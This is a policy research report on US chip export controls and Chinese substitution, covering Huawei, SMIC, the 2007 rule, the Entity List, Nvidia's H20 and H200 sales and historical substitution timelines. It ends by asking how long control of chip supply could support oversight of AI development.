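The limit on Huawei's output may shift as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC, can supply to Huawei. Nvidia also gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, and the two differences together produce the gap of nearly 200 times in total computing power. By 2028 the difference in memory should fall to 11 times, while the difference in computing power per gigabyte should grow to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output of computing power would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

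Huawei could instead pair more processing power with each gigabyte of memory, but it would need more dies from SMIC. SMIC has licensed its two most advanced processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese manufacturer, which should add capacity. Both firms would still depend on the imported lithography machines that China has been stockpiling.

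## Did US controls speed China up, or would it have done this anyway?

US controls probably did speed up the replacement of foreign chips and tools in China, mainly because customers who had preferred to buy abroad turned to Chinese makers. But the Chinese government had wanted to replace foreign suppliers since at least 2006, and it would have kept funding that work without the controls. The controls also held Chinese firms back by cutting them off from foreign machines, parts and advice that they had been learning from. A Chinese maker can therefore win more of its home market while its products fall further behind the best foreign ones, as has happened with Huawei's AI chips.

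### Plans without customers

Two papers from the think tank CSIS take opposing sides. In a 2026 paper on China's localisation drive, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls pushed Chinese companies towards Chinese chips after decades of government urging had failed, because the companies preferred better foreign ones. The government began its largest effort in 2014 and 2015. It included a national chip fund and the Made in China 2025 programme, and has cost an estimated $150 billion in public money. The government wanted Chinese makers to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached about 30%. Once Washington began cutting off some Chinese firms, others had their own reason to try local suppliers, because they might be next.

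Toolmakers need customers because they cannot find many of a machine's faults until a factory runs it in production, and few factories will volunteer to do that while they can buy a proven foreign machine. Customers matter to chip manufacturers too, and the controls on Huawei gave SMIC the business of China's most demanding chip designer.

CSIS's earlier paper on toolmakers argues that Beijing's plans came first. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025 called for Chinese-made EUV machines before 2030, and it came four years before the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling such machines to China. The national chip fund also invested in the etching company AMEC in 2015. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly after 2015, but its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021, when we would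 expect a jump if controls were the main cause. These figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which do not publish accounts.

Both cases are weaker than their supporters suggest. Shivakumar and his co-authors say that Chinese toolmakers, with 35% of the home market, have beaten the programme's 30% target. But the roadmap set that target for equipment on 20- to 14-nanometre production lines, and the 35% covers tools of every kind. Some of the recent rise may also have come from Chinese factories stockpiling foreign machines and then buying fewer. China's plans, in turn, missed their targets by so much that they are weak evidence that it would have reached today's position on the same schedule without the controls.

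The flash memory maker YMTC shows how hard it is to separate the effect of US controls from what China would have done anyway. In 2019 it began removing American equipment from its production, an effort that occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time. But in April 2018 the United States had cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that depended on American chips, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. YMTC was reacting to the action against ZTE, so a comparison of controlled and uncontrolled firms would miss this effect by counting YMTC as uncontrolled.

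### Solar cells and electric cars

The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet Chinese firms now dominate production of both the cells and the equipment. Electric cars followed a similar path, with direct foreign help. Tesla made a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018. A Chinese state newspaper reported that by November 2024, Chinese suppliers provided more than 95% of the parts for Tesla's Shanghai factory. Many of these suppliers now also supply Tesla's Chinese competitors, and most of Tesla's early Chinese employees have reportedly moved to those competitors.

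These industries undermine the claim that a country keeps its lead by continuing to sell. They are less useful for judging what would have happened in chips without the controls. Naura makes equipment for both solar cells and semiconductors and has had state support in both, but it has come much closer to the world's best in solar. CSIS attributes the difference mainly to the far greater complexity of chipmaking tools. If so, state money alone produced slow progress in chipmaking, and an extra push from the controls could have made more difference there than in solar. Chipmaking was already subject to some controls before 2018, however, since American policy had for decades kept the most advanced tools from China while allowing sales of older ones.

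### The 2007 rule

An older control offers a better comparison, because Washington shortened its list of goods before imposing it. In June 2007 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain goods with civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the Chinese buyer would put them to military use. The 2006 draft covered 77 product codes from the international customs system. After public comments, the department dropped 18 and kept 59.

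*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products from the 18 dropped codes. The estimated effect is how much more the first group changed after 2007 than the second. Suppose the average firm in the first group went from 10 patent applications a year to 18, while the average firm in the second went from 9 to 14. The estimated effect would be 3, because patenting rose in both groups and only the extra rise counts. The study also adjusts for each firm's earlier growth and research, and for changes in its county. The data run from 2000 to 2013.

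| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled goods | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Imports of those goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of those goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |
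| Sales | −3.4% |

The total number of patent applications rose by a smaller percentage than either of its two parts, which could not happen with simple averages. The percentages are approximate because the team estimated each outcome separately and used a transformation that reduces the weight of very large values.

The rule restricted only military uses, yet American sales almost stopped. Liu and colleagues think exporters avoided the risk because they could not trace their customers' ties to the military. The firms' imports from all countries fell by more than half, so they did not simply turn to Germany or Japan. They must have bought Chinese versions, made the goods themselves or done without. Privately owned firms account for most of the measured increase in innovation, and firms that had applied for patents before increased their applications more.

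The finding on related patents is the most robust. When the team matched each firm to a similar one by size, growth and earlier research, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, but the patent results still were. Another method, which used a much smaller sample because it needed complete records, weakened most results but still showed an increase in related patents.

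The comparison may also be biased because the department did not choose the 18 dropped codes at random. It considered military usefulness first, then the size of American exports and whether buyers could get the goods elsewhere. The goods it kept under control were therefore also the ones China had most reason to want to make itself. China's 2006 plan for self-sufficiency in semiconductors began at almost the same time, and electrical machinery, the customs category that includes chips, was one of the two largest categories of controlled goods. The team's checks cover state ownership, market concentration and trade policy, but not subsidies under that plan. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends up to 2006, which rules out many other explanations but not a plan that started that year.

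### What 361% means

The largest figure in the study is a 361% rise in patent applications related to the controlled goods among Chinese suppliers that made those goods and sold to the affected importers. These suppliers' other patent applications did not increase significantly. One would expect this pattern if the rule had brought them new customers.

The increase was about 0.07 related applications per supplier per year, which implies a very low starting rate of about 0.02. A group of 100 suppliers would have gone from roughly two applications a year to nine. Across the 1,321 suppliers in the affected group, the increase came to about 90 applications a year.

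The team also had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. Some of these firms may have become suppliers only because they had developed a replacement by then, and firms that tried and failed would be missing. Either problem would make the rule look more effective at spurring suppliers than it was.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of what firms can make. A firm can patent an improvement to a part it still cannot make reliably or cheaply, or master a difficult process and keep it secret. The count includes utility patents, which protect smaller inventions and are examined less thoroughly. Liu and colleagues found that applications later granted also rose, so mere copying of foreign patents is an unlikely explanation. They do not know whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in what the firms could make. The drop in sales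 suggests that by 2013 the replacements, on average, had not made up for what the firms had lost.

Under the 2007 rule, a Chinese firm could still hire foreign engineers and buy foreign machines for its research. In 2022 Washington restricted the machines, along with parts and American expertise for Chinese toolmakers, and brought in the Netherlands and Japan, which makes it harder to invent replacements. However, the Chinese government now spends far more and tells companies to buy the results. The percentages from 2007 are therefore a poor forecast for chips, though they support the general claim that losing a foreign input makes Chinese firms do more research.

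### Firms on the Entity List

Listing a company by name does it much more visible damage. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted companies between 2012 and 2024. After listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure rests on the few companies listed before 2020. The ratios that indicate whether a company can pay its debts did not change significantly, so the companies did not look close to failure.

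The result on survival is weaker than it sounds. The study included only companies with at least three years of accounts after being listed, so a company that closed within a year or two could not appear. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies had enough data. They were also fairly small, averaging about 640 employees before listing, so the averages are a poor guide to giants such as Huawei. SMIC, which Washington listed on looser terms than most, reported record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion for July to September 2026, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). It has had plenty of work from customers who can no longer use TSMC.

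The 58% may also overstate the damage because a listed company can move its business to a new, unlisted firm, which would appear in the listed company's accounts as a collapse in sales. Albertson and colleagues could not observe such moves. All three work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and they conclude that the list is a valuable tool.

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a preliminary paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese companies under US controls lost American suppliers and added Chinese ones, and that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. This result covers the number of suppliers, not their value or quality, so a company that replaced an excellent American supplier with a mediocre Chinese one would seem unharmed.

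The American suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that Washington had not targeted. They ended relationships with Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared later controls, or that their goods would be resold to a listed company. The pullback strongly supports the argument about customers, because it gave Chinese suppliers an opening with many more buyers than the controls covered.

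Some of the business went to suppliers outside China. Companies outside the United States that already sold to the targeted firms saw their revenue rise, especially those in countries allied with Washington. Until the allies adopted their own controls, the US controls led Chinese chipmakers to buy more from the Dutch company ASML.

American suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% in the 20 days after a customer was placed under export controls, and the 156 affected companies lost a total of about $130 billion in market value. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and they cut employment by about 7%, but they did not clearly cut investment.

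### Shrinking while doing more research

A company that can no longer buy an American part can lose much of its business and still do more research. Its sales fall because its product gets worse or it cannot fill orders, but a replacement for the part is now worth more to it. In the 2007 study, research spending rose by 49.1% while sales fell by 3.4%, so research spending as a share of sales rose by about half.

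The figures are more extreme for a listed company. A company with sales of 1 billion yuan might spend 50 million, or 5%, on research. If its sales fell by 58% and it raised research spending by 49%, it would spend about 75 million out of 420 million, or 18%. If sales were down by 82% in the fifth year, the same research budget would take 41% of them. Few companies could pay for that out of sales, so the extra research lasts only if the company has savings, a rich owner or state support. Albertson and colleagues found that cash holdings fell by about half after listing, which suggests that savings run down quickly.

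They also found that intangible assets, which include patents and licences, fell by 61% on average but began to recover in the fourth and fifth years. They think new patents may explain the recovery, and cite several studies that found more patenting and research at listed firms. They cannot confirm this with their own data, because the accounts do not separate patents from other intangible assets.

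Research can also grow at a different company from the one that shrank. A listed telecoms firm may sell less and cut staff while the Chinese chip designer it has turned to hires engineers. An official in Washington who looks only at the listed firm will see the control working and miss the new competitor.

### When Washington reopened sales

If the controls caused the substitution, lifting them should bring some customers back. Washington has twice lifted controls on Nvidia's AI chips. In one case, it stopped sales of the H20, the weakened model for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them, according to VectorShift, a software company that publishes summaries of earnings calls. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, a market that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought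 could be worth $50 billion a year.

The H200 was a better test because it is a much stronger chip. President Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and they faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

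Beijing then became the main obstacle. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month Chinese officials were considering admitting about 200,000 chips, less than half of what companies had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

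By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, two unnamed people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published by CNA). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason for stopping (*Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, The Straits Times).

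The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of those chips, they would have cost $4,000 each, while unofficial sellers on the mainland were asking about $110,000 per chip for eight-chip servers. Either the figure is wrong, or many of the chips in Hong Kong were sold in other quarters or had not yet been sold. If the figure is right, Beijing was holding back about two-thirds as much processing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

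### What happened to Chinese orders

Orders for Chinese chips kept growing. Shipments in China of graphics processors, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes, fell by 26% to 991,000 in the first half of 2026. Shipments of other AI chips rose by almost 80% to just over a million, and Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu's chip unit and Cambricon supplied 95% of them, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). Washington was willing to license the H200 for most of that period, but very few had arrived. The growth therefore shows that a change in American policy alone did not reduce orders for Chinese chips, but not what would have happened if 600,000 H200s had reached the data centres.

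Later evidence is thinner. Hygon reported revenue of 14.95 billion yuan for January to September, up 58% from a year earlier. In Global Times' *China’s semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026), the company credited a shift from policy-driven to market-driven substitution. Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia hardware count against that claim. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission from Washington, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. Alibaba has been ordering from Nvidia while renting out its own chips to more than 650 outside customers. Buyers have also been paying three times last year's price for smuggled or rerouted servers. They would not do this, or place such large orders, if they had come to prefer Chinese chips.

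The H200 episode suggests that Chinese AI chips still depend on protection from foreign competition, but that Beijing now provides much of it. In India in the 1990s, by contrast, laboratories went back to buying Crays once Washington relaxed its rules and the Indian government allowed it.

### Would selling more chips slow substitution?

Jensen Huang argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers. Kessler defended the H200 licences similarly, saying the sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". The argument was strongest in 2022, when Chinese companies could choose freely and mostly chose Nvidia. Each sale then kept a customer's programmers on Nvidia's software and deprived Huawei of a customer.

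By 2026 the Chinese government was deciding which sales took place. It told companies that they might get limited numbers of H200s for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, and that they should run finished models on Chinese processors. Analysts quoted in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as the goal. Under this policy, an extra H200 helps a Chinese AI company and takes little business from Huawei. Washington would loosen its limits on Chinese AI somewhat without slowing Chinese chipmaking much.

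A second reason to doubt the argument is that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory already kept Chinese chipmakers from meeting demand. Imported H200s would probably have lowered the prices of Chinese chips and the profits that fund research, but Huawei would still have sold nearly every chip it could make. Imports would matter more once Chinese memory production grows and Huawei has to look for buyers.

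Selling chips to China might also reduce Beijing's urgency to develop its own, as finished Russian rocket stages did for India's engine programme. There is little sign of this so far. Washington has changed its mind about both the H20 and the H200 within a year or so, and each reversal, even one that loosens the controls, reminds Chinese buyers that the next decision could go against them. To win them back, the United States would have to convince them that the supply will last, and it cannot do that with licences it reviews case by case.

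The effect of selling also depends on the product, because imported AI chips compete with Chinese ones, while imported lithography machines help Chinese factories make more chips. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers were generally free to train Chinese customers, help plan and repair their advanced factories, and sell parts to Chinese toolmakers. Some also did contract research on advanced processes. Looser controls on tools would probably slow the growth of the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC, but speed up SMIC's production of chips for Huawei.

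## How quickly does substitution happen, and what sets the pace?

The time from a control to a first working substitute has ranged from six months, for South Korean hydrogen fluoride, to 22 years, for India's rocket engine. Later milestones take much longer, and most substitutes have never reached them. Encryption is the only case in which customers clearly chose foreign substitutes while free to buy the original.

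### The cases in years

The table counts years from the start of each control. "Before" means the product already existed. A blank means there is no good evidence that the substitute reached the milestone by December 2026, or before its makers gave up.

| Case | Control | First working product | Volume production | Competitive without protection | Supplier's leverage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
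| Soviet computers | 1949 | About 2 | About 25 | | |
| Indian supercomputer | 1987 | 3 | | | About 8, for ordinary computing |
| Foreign encryption | Early 1990s | Before | Not meaningful | Under 10 | Under 10 |
| Indian cryogenic engine | May 1992 | 22 | | | 22 |
| ITAR-free satellites | March 1999 | 6 | | | |
| Rare earths outside China | July 2010 | 3 | 15, for ore only | | |
| Chinese supercomputer processors | February 2015 | Before | 1.3 | | |
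| Chinese EUV machine | 2019 | | | | |
| Korean hydrogen fluoride | July 2019 | 0.5 | 1.2 | | About 1, mostly |
| Korean EUV photoresist | July 2019 | 3.5 or less | 3.5 | | |
| Huawei phone processors | 2020 | 3 | 5 | | |
| Chinese etching and deposition tools | October 2022 | Before | 3 | | |
| Huawei AI chips | October 2022 | Before | 3.5 | | |
| Chinese immersion lithography | September 2023 | 3, still in testing | | | |
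| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | Under 2 (samples) | | | |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The satellite entry uses the date of Apstar 6, although some satellites sold as ITAR-free turned out to contain controlled parts. Japan's leverage over hydrogen fluoride counts as mostly gone after a year because Japan's share of Korean imports of the chemical had fallen to 9%, with little sign of damage to the chipmakers.

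The measured delay also depends on the starting date. Washington announced its refusal to supply China's supercomputing centres in February 2015, but Intel told The Register (2015) that the Commerce Department had informed it in August 2014 that it needed a licence. Counting from the earlier date, China took 22 months rather than 16 to unveil Sunway TaihuLight. Counting from July 1993, when Russia withdrew its offer of know-how, shortens the wait for India's engine only from 22 years to 20 and a half.

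### What separates months from decades

Substitution is quickest when another firm already sells the product. Within two years of the 1999 satellite rule, American firms' share of new orders had fallen sharply, because Astrium and Alcatel already built ordinary communications satellites. No firm yet sold a satellite without listed American parts, and the first took six years. Both substitutions happened in the same industry under the same rule, so most of the difference in speed probably comes from what was already on sale.

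Another supplier is useful only if it can resist pressure to stop selling. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article, India's engine contract was worth about $120 million to Russia. Washington offered Russia access to the commercial launch market and a part in the International Space Station if it gave up the contract, and threatened it with the loss of much larger sales if it did not. S. Chandrashekhar of the Indian space agency ISRO said he had warned colleagues that Moscow would give way. China kept its Russian connection, and Pollpeter (2023) told a US congressional commission that Russian know-how was instrumental in China's space and missile programmes, though he gave equal weight to long-term planning, money and a better-educated workforce.

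Substitution is also faster when a maker already has a related product. Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride and EUV photoresist on the same day. Korean companies already knew how to make hydrogen fluoride and could mass-produce a suitable grade in six months. Nobody in South Korea made the restricted photoresist, and a substitute took three and a half years. The comparison is imperfect because Japan soon began licensing photoresist again.

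A company's experience with a finished product helps less when it has to replace the product's parts. SpaceDaily's *Alcatel To Build Chinasat 6B GEO Bird For ChinaSatcom* reports that Alcatel had supplied Chinese operators since 1984 and delivered a complete satellite, Sinosat 1, in July 1998. Apstar 6 was the second satellite in Alcatel's new Spacebus 4000 series, according to Via Satellite's *Apstar 6 Satellite Successfully Launched* (2005). Alcatel had the customers and the basic design, but it still had to find other sources for its American components.

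The number of separate technologies to be developed also affects the pace, as two Indian projects show. C-DAC built its PARAM supercomputer with about 300 person-years of work, according to Kuvelkar. It bought the processors abroad, so its engineers could concentrate on linking them and writing software. ISRO's engineers had to develop almost everything in the cryogenic engine. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) lists problems with special alloys, high-speed turbines, insulation, fabrication techniques and handling extremely cold liquids.

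Such a project takes much longer when faults appear one at a time. In April 2010 the engine's first flight failed when a fuel pump stopped. ISRO modified the pump and ran nearly 35 ground tests before trying again in August 2013, when a fuel leak in another stage of the rocket halted the launch 75 minutes before lift-off. Engineers then found cracks in the fuel tank and changed its alloy before the successful flight in January 2014.

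A simple model gives an idea of the difference. Suppose a product needs *n* new parts, engineers work on all of them at once, and each takes three years on average, with the same chance of success in any month. The average wait for the last part is

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) years

If engineers can work on all the parts at once, substitution takes 3 years for one part, about 7 for five and about 11 for twenty. But if they can discover each problem only after solving the one before, the times add up, and five parts take 15 years. Real projects fall somewhere between these two cases.

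Customers then have to approve the new source. Samsung's approval may have taken eight of the 14 months between Japan's restrictions and the first announced use of Korean hydrogen fluoride. The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer had no such delay, because the state was paying for both the computer and its processor. By contrast, no factory adopted the immersion lithography machine that the Chinese company SMEE announced in 2023.

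The size of the protected market determines how much makers of substitutes can spend on improving them. ITAR-free satellites never had more than a small part of the market. In *China Launches New Communications Satellite* (Choi, 2007), officials at Thales Alenia Space said making the whole range ITAR-free would lower costs by raising volume, but they feared their suppliers could not keep up with demand. Chinese toolmakers have had a much larger market, and the government's purchasing rule now reserves part of it for them.

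The Soviet bloc was also a large protected market, and its computers never became competitive. A Hoover Institution review of research on Soviet technology found that the planned economy kept the country from using Western technology to innovate. Protection seems to help most when several makers compete for customers who can refuse a poor product. China has dozens of competing toolmakers, though the purchasing rule makes it harder for factories to turn down every domestic supplier.

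Stockpiles give buyers more time to find substitutes when the goods wear out slowly than when they get used up. Huawei ran through its stock of phone processors before it had a replacement, but the immersion lithography machines that Chinese factories bought from ASML can keep printing chips for years while Chinese-made machines are being tested.

India planned its engine programme around a stock of Russian engines. According to The Space Review, Russia was allowed to sell India six finished engines, and ISRO expected to have an Indian engine ready by the time it had used them. By early 2014, six launches had used Russian engines, and the only earlier flight with an Indian engine had failed.

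### Matching the denied product and closing the gap

A buyer can match the product it was denied and still be far behind, because the original supplier keeps improving. Suppose a control blocks a chip with a performance of 100. The best domestic chip scores 12.5, so it needs to double three times to reach 100. Foreign chips double in performance every two years. The results depend on how fast the domestic maker improves:

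| Domestic performance doubles every | Years to reach 100 | Foreign lead at that point | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 4.5 | 4.8 times | 18 |
| 2 years | 6 | 8 times | Never |
| 2.5 years | 7.5 | 13.5 times | Never |

Matching the denied chip takes three times the domestic doubling time. Closing the gap takes

3 ÷ (1/*d* − 1/*f*) years

where *d* and *f* are the domestic and foreign doubling times. In the first row, the domestic maker gains only one-sixth of a doubling on its rivals each year, so it needs 18 years to gain three. In the second row it matches the denied chip after six years, but its rivals have the same eightfold lead they started with. An observer could truthfully report either that the control had failed after six years or that it had preserved the whole lead.

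At the end of 2025, Huawei's phone processors still had not matched the 5-nanometre ones that TSMC made for it in 2020. TSMC's most advanced process was already 3 nanometres when Huawei released its phone with a 7-nanometre processor in August 2023, according to *High Technology Competition*.

India's engine was close enough to the Russian one to do the same job, but that job had become less valuable. The January 2014 flight carried a 1,982-kilogram satellite, according to an answer in the Parliament of India (2014), which called the launch a major advance towards self-reliance for satellites of about two tonnes. Chinasat 6B, launched in 2007, weighed 4,500 kilograms. The original supplier can also cut its price. By the late 1990s, Outlook India reported, Cray was "slashing prices" to win back Indian customers, which made it harder for PARAM to compete.

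In other industries, the standard that substitutes must meet hardly changes. Once hydrogen fluoride is pure enough for the most demanding chip factories, a purer grade is of little use. A 128-bit cipher key is far too long to guess, so a foreign firm that offered 128-bit encryption in the 1990s had no more catching up to do on key length. That helps explain why encryption reached all the milestones that apply to it.

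Goswami argues that denial works worst in fast-changing fields such as AI and best in slow-changing ones such as nuclear technology. In the example, however, fast foreign progress keeps the buyer behind. Both can be true, because rapid progress soon makes any given level of performance easy to obtain while the newest level remains out of reach. A study of satellites by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that controls lose much of their effect as a cutting-edge technology becomes a commodity.

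How much a substitute matters depends on what the government wants the control to do. If the aim is to deny a buyer a computer fast enough for a certain weapon, the control stops mattering once the buyer can build one. If the aim is to stay ahead in a commercial or military race, the remaining technology gap matters more. *Hard Then, Harder Now* warns against taking comfort in that gap, since the Soviet Union trailed in technology for decades and was still a formidable military rival. It also says that Huawei came back "arguably stronger" from American controls. That may be true of its range of products and its software, but hardly of its phone processors.

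TaihuLight is a partial exception. Its processors belonged to an older, 28-nanometre generation, but it had enough of them to lead the world ranking. A report from the NSA and the US Department of Energy concluded that China had reached "near-peer status" in high-performance computing. A state that will pay for enough chips and electricity can sometimes match a rival's system with less advanced chips.

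### Attempts to compare the cases

Goswami, of the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, has made the broadest published comparison. He sorts each control by how much of the supply chain the countries imposing it hold and how well they cooperate. Nuclear controls score high on both. He sorts the targets by their research ability and their access to other partners. India's space programme had strong research and some outside help, while North Korea, which tried to get advanced chipmaking technology, had neither.

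He concludes that denial works only when several countries control the supply together and the target can neither adapt nor turn to other partners. His example of success is Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, but military action also played a part there, so the case is weak evidence about export controls alone. For strong targets, he recommends limiting controls on emerging technology to five to seven years. He presents this and his other thresholds, such as holding 70% of world production before attempting full denial, as illustrations to be replaced with measured values.

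Goswami expects controls to hold China back severely for three to five years and China to reach parity within about a decade. He thinks Chinese chips will be good enough for most civilian and military uses by 2030. He bases these forecasts on an analogy with India's space programme, where the engine alone took 22 years. He says China will move much faster than India did, but he does not calculate how much faster.

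His categories also leave a lot to judgement. He places the chip controls among those with weak allied cooperation in one passage, but in another he says they initially seem to combine strong control with strong cooperation. He credits Japan with reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths in five years, although China still dominates refining.

CSET's study covers only satellites but reaches a compatible conclusion. It found that controls usually delay a determined rival without stopping it, and that they work better when suppliers are concentrated in a few places. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares encryption, satellites and CoCom, and attributes the failure of the encryption controls to knowledge that spread through academic publication and open-source software. That explanation fits the speed of substitution in encryption, though none of the three studies measures the time to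 each milestone in a way that would allow a statistical test.

### What the record cannot show

Writers usually pick these cases because something notable happened. CEPA's *H200*, an article on "export control failures" by a Washington think tank, argues that policymakers imposing controls since the 1980s have underestimated other countries' ability to find substitutes. A list of failures cannot show how common failure is. Suppose 100 controls led to 20 substitutes, and writers described 15 of those 20 cases but only two of the 80 without substitutes. Substitution would then appear in 15 of the 17 published cases, or 88%, when the true rate was 20%.

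Missing cases could also bias estimates of how quickly substitution happens. A buyer who tried for five years and gave up may leave no product or press release behind, so the known cases probably favour fast and successful projects. Controls that deter firms from starting a project can also be hard to detect, because those firms have nothing to report.

Many projects began before the control, so the recorded times understate how long the substitutes took to develop. JW Insights, a Chinese chip news site, says the 2015 ban boosted China's efforts to build its own processors, but it also dates the first Sunway processor to 2006. Counted from then, the TaihuLight supercomputer took ten years. The Lynas rare-earth plant in Malaysia took six years counted from its approval in 2007, not the three in the table. CSIS makes the same point about Chinese chipmaking tools. The studies of the 2007 rule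 and the Entity List cannot be used to correct these times, because they do not date the arrival of a substitute.

The cases are also too few and too different for an average to mean much. In nine of them, not counting the Chinese immersion machine still in testing, a first working product followed the control. The average delay for those nine is five years, using the upper figure wherever the date is uncertain, but it falls to just under three without India's engine. Seven of the 15 rows are Chinese chip technologies, which share much of their state support and many of their foreign suppliers, so they are closer to one large case than to seven independent ones.

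Leaving out unfinished cases also biases the average downward. China has worked on an EUV machine throughout the seven years since the Netherlands stopped sales, but the average excludes the project because it has not yet made a chip. If it succeeds in 2030, the date Reuters' sources thought realistic, it will enter the table at 11 years and raise the average to about five and a half.

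## How long could control of chip supply support oversight of AI?

Control of chip supply could probably support monitoring of most large AI developers for the rest of this decade, because Chinese chipmakers are forecast to supply only a small share of the world's new AI compute. It would be less effective at keeping China from training advanced models, since training one takes only a small share of the world's chips. How long the control stays useful also depends on how much computing power the most dangerous AI systems will need and how soon they arrive.

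### What makes chips governable

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies three properties that set chips apart from data, algorithms and trained models. Governments can detect large numbers of chips in use, because a big training run needs a building full of machines and a great deal of electricity. They can withhold chips through export controls and licences. They can also count the operations that chips perform, which gives a rough idea of how capable the resulting model may be. A trained model is a file, and the leading openly published ones take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), so anyone can copy one onto an ordinary disk.

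European Union law already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so a single chip would need about 160 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand chips would need about six days at full speed, though real runs take longer because chips spend time waiting for data. A developer with a hundred hidden chips would need more than a year and a half.

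TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

AI training is harder to detect when the operator is trying to hide it. An electricity meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published error rate for detecting training runs from their power use. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China could put a large cluster in an aluminium smelter or near a hydroelectric dam, where its power use would not stand out. The EU rule does not solve this problem because it relies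 on developers to report their own figures.

### How much control each use needs

Preventing a country from training models as capable as the world's best takes a near monopoly on chip supply. The largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips when CSIS made its assessment. Epoch AI estimated the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so a run of that size needed about 0.5% of it. Even a supplier with 96% of the market could not have been sure of keeping a determined country below that level.

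To monitor the largest training sites, an overseer needs only those sites to run on chips whose owners are accountable to it, by law or as a condition of sale. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long so that they can bill for them, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as possible today. A foreign chipmaker outside the arrangement makes little difference until someone builds a comparable site with its chips. Training is the stage to monitor because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, while the finished model can run on a few.

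Mutual verification, in which rival governments agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance, does not require either side to be able to cut off the other's chip supply. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Neither country supplied the other's weapons. An agreement between the United States and China could likewise cover the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei.

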